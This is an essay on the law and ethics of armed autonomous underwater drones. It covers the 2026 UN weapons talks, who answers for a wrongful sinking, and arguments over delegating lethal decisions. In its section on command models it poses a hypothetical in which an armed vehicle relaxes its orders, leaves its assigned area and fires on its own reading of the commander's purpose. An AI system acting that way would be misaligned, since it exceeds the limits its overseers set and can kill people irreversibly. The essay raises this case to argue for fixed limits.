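Supporters of a treaty argue that autonomous weapons raise new problems and that technology is moving faster than diplomacy. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument before the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva in November 2026. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press).

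The United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. Washington had suggested spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report that relays The Guardian, describes some states as arguing that international humanitarian law is already sufficient. They have a point, because distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to every weapon, and parties to Additional Protocol I must review the legality of new ones. But as the two-day example shows, those rules do not set a maximum time without contact or the level of certainty required of the software, so two careful commanders could reach opposite conclusions.

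Reports conflict on whether France and Germany wanted binding rules. As the conference opened, WGCU listed them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for such rules. Antena 3 later listed them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. The same report describes European and NATO states as supporting or open to a new protocol, so the French and German positions may have depended on the wording under discussion.

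The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution of a General Assembly committee in which 163 states called for negotiations, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

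All 128 parties to the convention have to agree on any result, so a single government can block it. Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, but the countries with the most advanced armed UUVs might then stay out. Drafters will also have to decide whether the instrument covers the sea. The convention's existing rules on mines exclude anti-ship mines, and a similar exception could leave the law on underwater weapons largely unchanged.

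### Who answers for an unlawful attack

If the UUV sinks a neutral country's submarine, the state operating the UUV is the easiest party to hold responsible, because a state answers for what its armed forces do with their weapons, and the victim need not prove that any individual committed a crime. Getting the state to pay is harder. After the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States eventually agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting legal liability.

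The commander who released the UUV is the person most likely to face charges. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and some courts accept recklessness, so an honest mistake made while relying on properly tested software would probably not qualify. A commander who had read that the classifier could not tell neutral submarines from hostile ones, and sent the UUV into shared waters anyway, would have a much weaker defense. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders also answer for crimes by subordinates that they should have prevented or punished. This doctrine fits a UUV poorly because the vehicle cannot commit a crime, so prosecutors would have to focus on the commander's own decision to release it.

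An operator may only have loaded the mission plan or approved a target from a 20-byte label. If the label was false and the operator could not check it, a war crimes conviction would be unlikely. Military law in many countries also punishes negligence, which would be easier to prove against someone who ignored contrary evidence or skipped a required check. RMIT University warns that civilians who remotely operate UUVs in a war may also expose themselves to attack as if they had joined the fighting forces.

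The maker is usually harder to hold responsible. Prosecutors would normally have to prove that its staff knowingly helped to commit a crime, and selling a defective classifier falls well short of that. Civil claims also face obstacles, at least in the United States. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the government and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because American law bars claims that arise from combat. The navy that bought the vehicle could still take action against a maker that concealed failed tests, but this would not necessarily compensate the victims.

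All of these cases would depend on records. RMIT University recommends designing UUVs so that investigators can find out whether a vehicle followed its programming and whether that programming complied with international law. A vehicle that explodes with its target destroys its own log, so the navy would need to keep copies ashore of the orders, the software version and the test results the commander saw before release.

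## The ethical arguments over delegating lethal decisions

Even if lawyers agreed on how to classify an armed UUV, people could disagree about whether a navy should let it decide to kill, because a lawful attack can still be wrong. Most philosophers who write about autonomous weapons have aircraft or ground robots in mind, but *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (Sparrow and Lucas, 2016) examines the question for vehicles on and under the sea.

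The philosophers Sparrow and Lucas are on opposite sides of the wider debate about autonomous weapons, so they leave open whether such weapons are wrong in themselves. If they are, using them at sea is wrong too. Sparrow and Lucas therefore neither approve nor reject armed UUVs. They conclude that if machines ever become able to identify legitimate targets, this will happen at sea before it happens on land. They also think that weighing harm against military advantage will remain very hard for a machine, and that the customs of seafarers create duties with no direct equivalent in land warfare.

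### What seafarers owe each other

Sparrow and Lucas argue that the duty of rescue at sea arises because the sea can kill anyone who travels on it and few people go there alone. The custom works like mutual insurance, since everyone at sea is safer if others will come to their aid. It extends to enemy sailors once they are in the water. A crew may decline only if it cannot help or if helping would endanger the ship and the people aboard.

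A UUV has no crew to endanger, which suggests that the duty to help is stronger for a UUV than for a crewed submarine. But nobody blames a cruise missile for failing to rescue people, because it has no means of doing so. Together, these points give a navy a reason to build vehicles that cannot help. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that larger vehicles could carry life rafts or locator beacons. Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard, in *Naval robots and rescue*, go further, arguing that governments should require some capacity for rescue in any uncrewed system meant for war at sea. This seems reasonable for an XLUUV, since a packed raft would take up little of Orca's 34-foot payload bay, but a REMUS small enough for two people to lift could hardly carry one.

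Whether an armed UUV is a vessel or a weapon also affects the moral judgment of an attack on a surrendering ship. If a warship surrenders while a torpedo is already running towards it, Sparrow and Lucas call the sinking a tragedy but not a crime. If a vessel fires on a ship that has clearly surrendered, they call it a war crime. A navy that described its UUV as a weapon could argue that, like a torpedo, it had been released before the surrender. Sparrow and Lucas find this excuse much less convincing when days pass between release and attack, so the length of the delay probably matters more than what the UUV is called.

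### Does the sea suit autonomous weapons?

The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. A machine may choose targets only where it can tell legitimate ones from others about as well as a human crew can.
2. The sea has few civilians, and warships differ from other ships in sound and shape.
3. Machines will therefore meet this standard at sea before they meet it elsewhere.

It works best for attacks on submarines, since the few civilian ones mostly work around oil rigs and seabed cables.

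The best reply is that an armed underwater drone will wait where ships gather, not in an average patch of ocean. Suppose its software correctly identifies 95 per cent of enemy warships as targets and wrongly identifies 1 per cent of merchant ships as targets. In open ocean, with one warship and four merchant ships passing each day, about 4 per cent of the ships it identified as targets would be merchant ships. In a strait as busy as Hormuz was in 2025, with one warship among 138 ships a day, about 59 per cent would be.

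A fishing boat drifting with its engine off makes so little noise that a UUV listening for other vessels near its target may not detect it.

Sparrow and Lucas think that telling a neutral warship from an enemy one can require judging where the ship has been and whether it is behaving threateningly. A UUV could avoid this problem by attacking only vessels that are firing, but it would then be of little use for ambushes or closing off an area.

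Disguise may at first work less well against machines than against people. A warship may legally fly a false flag, but Sparrow and Lucas expect autonomous weapons to rely on sound or radar shape, which are harder to fake. An enemy who knows which sounds a UUV is listening for still has good reason to imitate them, and submarines already use decoys that imitate sounds.

Surrender and distress are the hardest conditions to recognise underwater. Ships surrender with flags, lights and changes of behaviour, but sonar cannot detect flags or lights. A badly damaged ship may be harmless but unable to signal, and people in a raft make almost no sound. Sparrow and Lucas raise the possibility of a standard "surrender beacon". It would help only if every navy fitted one, and a UUV would have to act on the signal even though an enemy might fake it. Submarine crews also rely more on sound than on sight,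 but an officer who is unsure can raise a periscope or wait.

Even a very accurate weapon could keep merchant ships in port. Sparrow and Lucas point out that freedom of navigation depends on whether owners are willing to send ships to sea, so fear can matter as much as the actual danger, as it did in Hormuz in 2026. They nevertheless expect governments to eventually permit armed UUVs, as they did with submarines.

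#### Judging whether an attack is worth the harm

Sparrow thinks such judgments will be beyond machines for the foreseeable future, while Lucas thinks machines might eventually make them better than people do. The judgments are a little easier at sea, where there are fewer units to consider and usually fewer civilians nearby. But both think the moral calculation should include the lives of enemy sailors and damage to the sea itself. By their reasoning, if an agreed surrender were to take effect the next day, it would be wrong to sink a submarine that posed no immediate threat, even with no civilians within a hundred miles.

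*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 papers published between 2013 and 2023 and reported that there was no practical method for making a machine reproduce this kind of judgment. AI has improved a great deal since then, and a newer system might well write a convincing justification for an attack, but that would not show that its judgment was sound.

### The case for delegation

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Best reply |
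|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer sailors at risk | Commanders should spare their sailors needless danger. A UUV can do some dangerous jobs with nobody aboard. | Navies should give those jobs to UUVs. | This is a reason to remove the crew. A person could still approve each attack. |
| No fear or fatigue | Frightened, angry or tired people make fatal mistakes. Machines have no such feelings. | Machines will kill fewer people by mistake. | Machines make other mistakes, which may be more frequent. |
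| Defence without contact | A state may defend itself. Sometimes the only weapon in position is a UUV that nobody can reach. | The UUV may fire without asking. | Nobody can tell it that the threat has ended. |

Sparrow and Lucas say that taking crews off submersibles wherever possible is "arguably a moral imperative". This is hard to dispute for mine hunting, surveys and intelligence gathering, because those missions need no decision to kill. On armed missions, a person could still approve each attack, but that reply is weaker underwater because it is harder to stay in contact with a submersible than with an aerial drone, whose pilot can usually do so. A navy that protects its crew by accepting a higher chance of sinking a neutral ship moves the danger to people who never agreed to bear it.

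*Vincennes* is good evidence that stress can cause fatal mistakes. The Tornado shooting in 2003 shows that machines can cause them too, since the false missile on the display had nothing to do with fear. Only testing can settle which kind of mistake is more common. If machines did kill fewer innocent people, restricting them would be hard to justify, an argument that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets out, but it depends mostly on whether they would.

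Machines may also provide more reliable evidence of wrongdoing than human witnesses. *Warfare* (2026) cites research suggesting that up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. A UUV that returns after firing a torpedo could bring back a full record.

The argument from defence is strongest for a barrier at the mouth of a harbour. If a government at war has warned all submarines to stay out, one that enters submerged has ignored the warning. In the open ocean, a submarine could belong to anyone and be going anywhere. The UUV has no life to defend, so it should fire to save itself only if people depend on its survival.

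### The case against delegation

#### Nobody may be answerable

1. Killing in war is permissible only if someone can fairly answer for each death.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills people whom nobody intended or expected it to kill, its makers and users cannot fairly answer for their deaths, and neither can the machine.
3. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) summarises a well-known version of this argument that Sparrow made in 2007. The best reply is that a person decided to use the weapon and can answer for that decision. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues add that a chain of human decisions always leads up to a weapon's deployment.

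The reply works well when the commander was reckless, but less well when everyone was careful and the UUV still sank the wrong submarine. Yet careful officers aboard crewed ships also sometimes kill the wrong people without deserving blame, so the demand that someone be answerable for every death seems too strong.

Responsibility is easier to evade when a UUV is out of contact for a long time. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes how so much time can pass between the authorisation and the attack that a commander can claim not to have known what the system was doing. This would be a poor excuse for a commander who chose a mission with two days out of contact, because not knowing was part of the plan. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the states in the UN weapons talks have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines. A navy therefore cannot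 blame the UUV, but it still has to decide which person is accountable for what the UUV does.

Blame is only one part of responsibility. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) separates it from three other things that may be missing: someone who can explain the decision, an explanation to the public, and someone with enough awareness and power to prevent the harm. If a UUV sank a neutral submarine, a navy could punish an officer and still keep the explanation secret, but only prevention would have helped the crew. A navy can make prevention more likely by naming, before each release, an officer with the duty and authority to refuse it.

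#### A machine cannot weigh a life

1. Killing is permissible only if a person has considered what the deaths mean and judged the reason good enough.
2. Software can calculate, but it cannot understand what a death means.
3. Leaving the decision to software is therefore wrong, however accurate it is.

Sparrow and Lucas attribute the disagreement over delegating lethal decisions to two views of the rules of war. On one view, the rules exist to protect civilians, so a machine that protects them as well as a person does should be acceptable. On the other, the rules are demands on whoever decides to kill, and a machine cannot meet them because no human will be present at the moment of attack.

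The best reply, from *The AI Risk Spectrum*, is that people already delegate life-and-death decisions to air defences, and that insisting on human control might cause more deaths. The comparison is imperfect because air defences often aim at missiles, which have no one aboard, while a submarine may carry dozens of people.

Naval war also weakens the objection because an attacker can seldom strike some of the people on a ship without endangering all of them. An officer who fires a torpedo therefore does not consider each sailor either, but can consider whether it is necessary to sink this vessel, with everyone in it, today. A commander who releases a UUV can make much the same judgment for the next few hours, but with less and less confidence after that.

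#### Low risk may make force easier to use

1. Fear of losing their own people restrains leaders from using force.
2. UUVs remove much of that fear.
3. Leaders who have UUVs will use force more often, so more people may die even if each attack is accurate.

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts this among the main objections to autonomous weapons. Cools and Maathuis describe a related danger, that a government will be tempted to strike first because the weapons offer speed, precision and safety for its own side. *The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions studies suggesting that countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems. This is hard to establish from real wars, because the states that buy such systems may already be more willing to fight.

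The best reply is that any weapon that protects its user has this effect, and a remotely controlled UUV lowers the risk as much as an autonomous one. The objection is therefore a better reason to require political approval for armed missions than to require a person to approve each shot.

### Mines and torpedoes as a test

Anyone who objects to armed underwater drones has to explain what makes them worse than sea mines and homing torpedoes, or object to those weapons too.

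| Objection to armed UUVs | Does it also apply to sea mines? | Does it also apply to homing torpedoes? | Would better performance answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It may hit the wrong target | Yes, and more strongly, since most mines distinguish ships crudely | Less, because a person usually chose the target minutes earlier | Largely, if tests in similar waters confirmed it |
| Nobody may be answerable | Less, because a mine's behaviour is simple to foresee | Hardly | Partly: there would be fewer wrongful deaths, but the rest would be harder to foresee |
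| A machine cannot weigh a life | Yes | Hardly, on a short run | No |
| Low risk may make force easier to use | Yes, if the side laying them faces little danger | Less, if a crewed submarine has to come within range | No, and it might increase the temptation |

A sea mine sinks whatever passes, without a person deciding at the last moment. People who think that a human must weigh each killing when it happens should therefore oppose sea mines as well as armed UUVs, and some people hold this position about landmines. It would be inconsistent to accept sea mines but reject a UUV only because no person makes that final decision.

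Defenders of armed UUVs argue that if navies may lay mines, they may also use UUVs, which choose their targets more carefully. But whether a mine is tolerable also depends on its fixed position and on its being simple enough for people to predict. Sparrow and Lucas are cautious about drawing lessons from CAPTOR, a moored anti-submarine weapon that had attracted little protest when they wrote. It had killed no civilians, and they expect opinion to change sharply the first time an autonomous weapon hits a passenger ship.

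A UUV that attacks minutes after a person has chosen its target is morally close to a torpedo. As the delay grows to hours, it becomes more like a mine, except that it can move.

### Three middle positions

Suppose an armed UUV is following a submarine outside an enemy port. Its link to an officer ashore fails just after the officer confirms that the submarine is hostile, but before the officer approves an attack. The UUV travels at three knots and the submarine at five. The submarine is eight kilometres from the edge of the assigned area and will leave it in about 50 minutes. If the two vessels are close together now and the UUV can detect the submarine up to five kilometres away, the UUV will lose track of it about half an hour after it leaves the area.

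#### Delegating everything except attack

Under this rule the UUV may navigate, search, classify and follow, but it may not fire without a person's approval. It would keep tracking the submarine and try to restore contact, perhaps by releasing a buoy.

Sparrow and Lucas give an argument for such a rule. Attackers must take all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on the danger to their own people. Since a UUV has no crew, it could reasonably be required to use active sonar, surface or wait for permission, even if this led to its destruction. The strongest version of this argument would imply that every fully autonomous attack is wrong. Sparrow and Lucas also give two replies. A navy may take the vehicle's military value into account, and losing the vehicle may endanger friendly forces that rely on it.

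In the example, the rule probably means letting the submarine go. A frigate that received the buoy's message from 50 nautical miles away would need two hours to arrive at 25 knots, and the UUV would have lost the submarine about 40 minutes before then. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) makes the general point that waiting for a separate weapon gives the submarine's crew time for countermeasures, and that arming the tracking vehicle would shorten the wait. Losing a submarine is usually bearable when it is leaving for a routine patrol, but it would be much harder to accept if the submarine was about to fire missiles at a city.

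A less strict rule would let the UUV attack without human approval when the risk of error was low and require it to ask a person otherwise. Sparrow and Lucas doubt that this solves much, because estimating the chance of a mistake may be as hard as identifying the target. The rule also leaves open what the UUV should do when it needs approval but cannot ask for it.

A machine can influence the decision to kill even when humans carry out the attack. If the frigate's crew fires because of the UUV's label, the software has largely determined who dies, because people often miss labelling errors.

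#### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful human command*, Devitt (2023) proposed that people set out in advance what an autonomous weapon may do in various situations. She took the idea from medicine, where patients can leave instructions for when they are unable to speak. Hepworth and colleagues use the phrase "meaningful human command" for a different model, based on how officers command distant subordinates. The commander states the mission's purpose, intended result and limits, and the machine works out how to achieve that result. They think constant supervision defeats the purpose of autonomy and gives an enemy a communications link to attack.

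Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imagined ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through at first, but the vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it when the message arrives partway through. The researchers present this as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show.

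The same freedom would be dangerous in an armed UUV. The vehicle could follow the submarine out of its assigned area and sink it there, on the grounds that sinking submarines was the commander's purpose. Approval afterwards could not undo the sinking if the target was the wrong one. The orders therefore need to separate limits that the vehicle may relax, such as its route or speed, from those it may never relax, such as its area, its permitted targets and the time its permission ends.

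Under orders like that, the UUV in the example could fire during the 50 minutes if the commander had allowed for a lost link, the track was unbroken and no other vessel was within the torpedo's reach. Once the submarine crossed the boundary, the UUV would have to hold fire.

Hepworth and colleagues say command requires two-way communication. A UUV can partly meet this requirement before launch by showing the commander how it has interpreted the orders. They also consider machines well suited to accepting risk, but this seems wrong when the decision is lethal. Software may estimate a 5 per cent chance that a submarine is neutral, but a person has to decide whether it is right to expose the crew to that risk. Hepworth and colleagues also hold the military unit as a whole accountable, which could leave no individual to answer for an attack unless the orders name the officer who set each limit.

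#### Humans as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares opaque AI systems to combat dogs. A handler cannot read a dog's mind, but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave, and answers for the decision to take it off the leash. Wood wants the handlers of AI systems to take part in the training, try to trick the system, and help diagnose its faults after each mission. Their job includes stopping any attack they judge too dangerous to civilians. He also holds that nobody may use a weapon that is fundamentally unpredictable.

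Wood describes where the comparison between dogs and AI systems fails. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while an AI system may fail because of bad data or enemy interference, and a fault can spread through a network to many vehicles at once. Handlers may also become too attached to their machines. He cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. He suggests pairing handlers with the software, which survives if the vehicle is lost.

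The comparison has a further weakness underwater. A dog's handler can usually see the dog and call it back, but a UUV's handler may see nothing after launch. The "gut feelings" that Wood values would have to guide the handler before launch.

They could still be useful. In the example, a handler might remember that the UUV once lost a submarine behind a layer of warm water and then followed a different one. That handler would insist on an order never to fire after a break in the track. If the UUV had held its track reliably in similar waters, the handler might agree to let it fire during the 50 minutes, and would share responsibility for the result. It would be unfair to blame the handler for a fault the manufacturer hid, or for a release a superior ordered despite the handler's refusal.

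Wood offers no experimental evidence for the argument, and familiarity could make handlers too trusting. A navy could test this by comparing how many of a UUV's errors its handlers and ordinary operators each catch.

The handler's knowledge shows which limits the commander's orders should contain, and the Ethical Control method offers a way to write those limits down. Both the knowledge and the orders would allow a shot that the rule against autonomous attack forbids. In the 50 minutes after the link fails, that shot is defensible if the submarine poses a serious threat, because a person identified it less than an hour earlier and the UUV has followed it since. After two days without a link, or after a break in the track, the human judgment behind the attack would be out of date, so the UUV should not fire.
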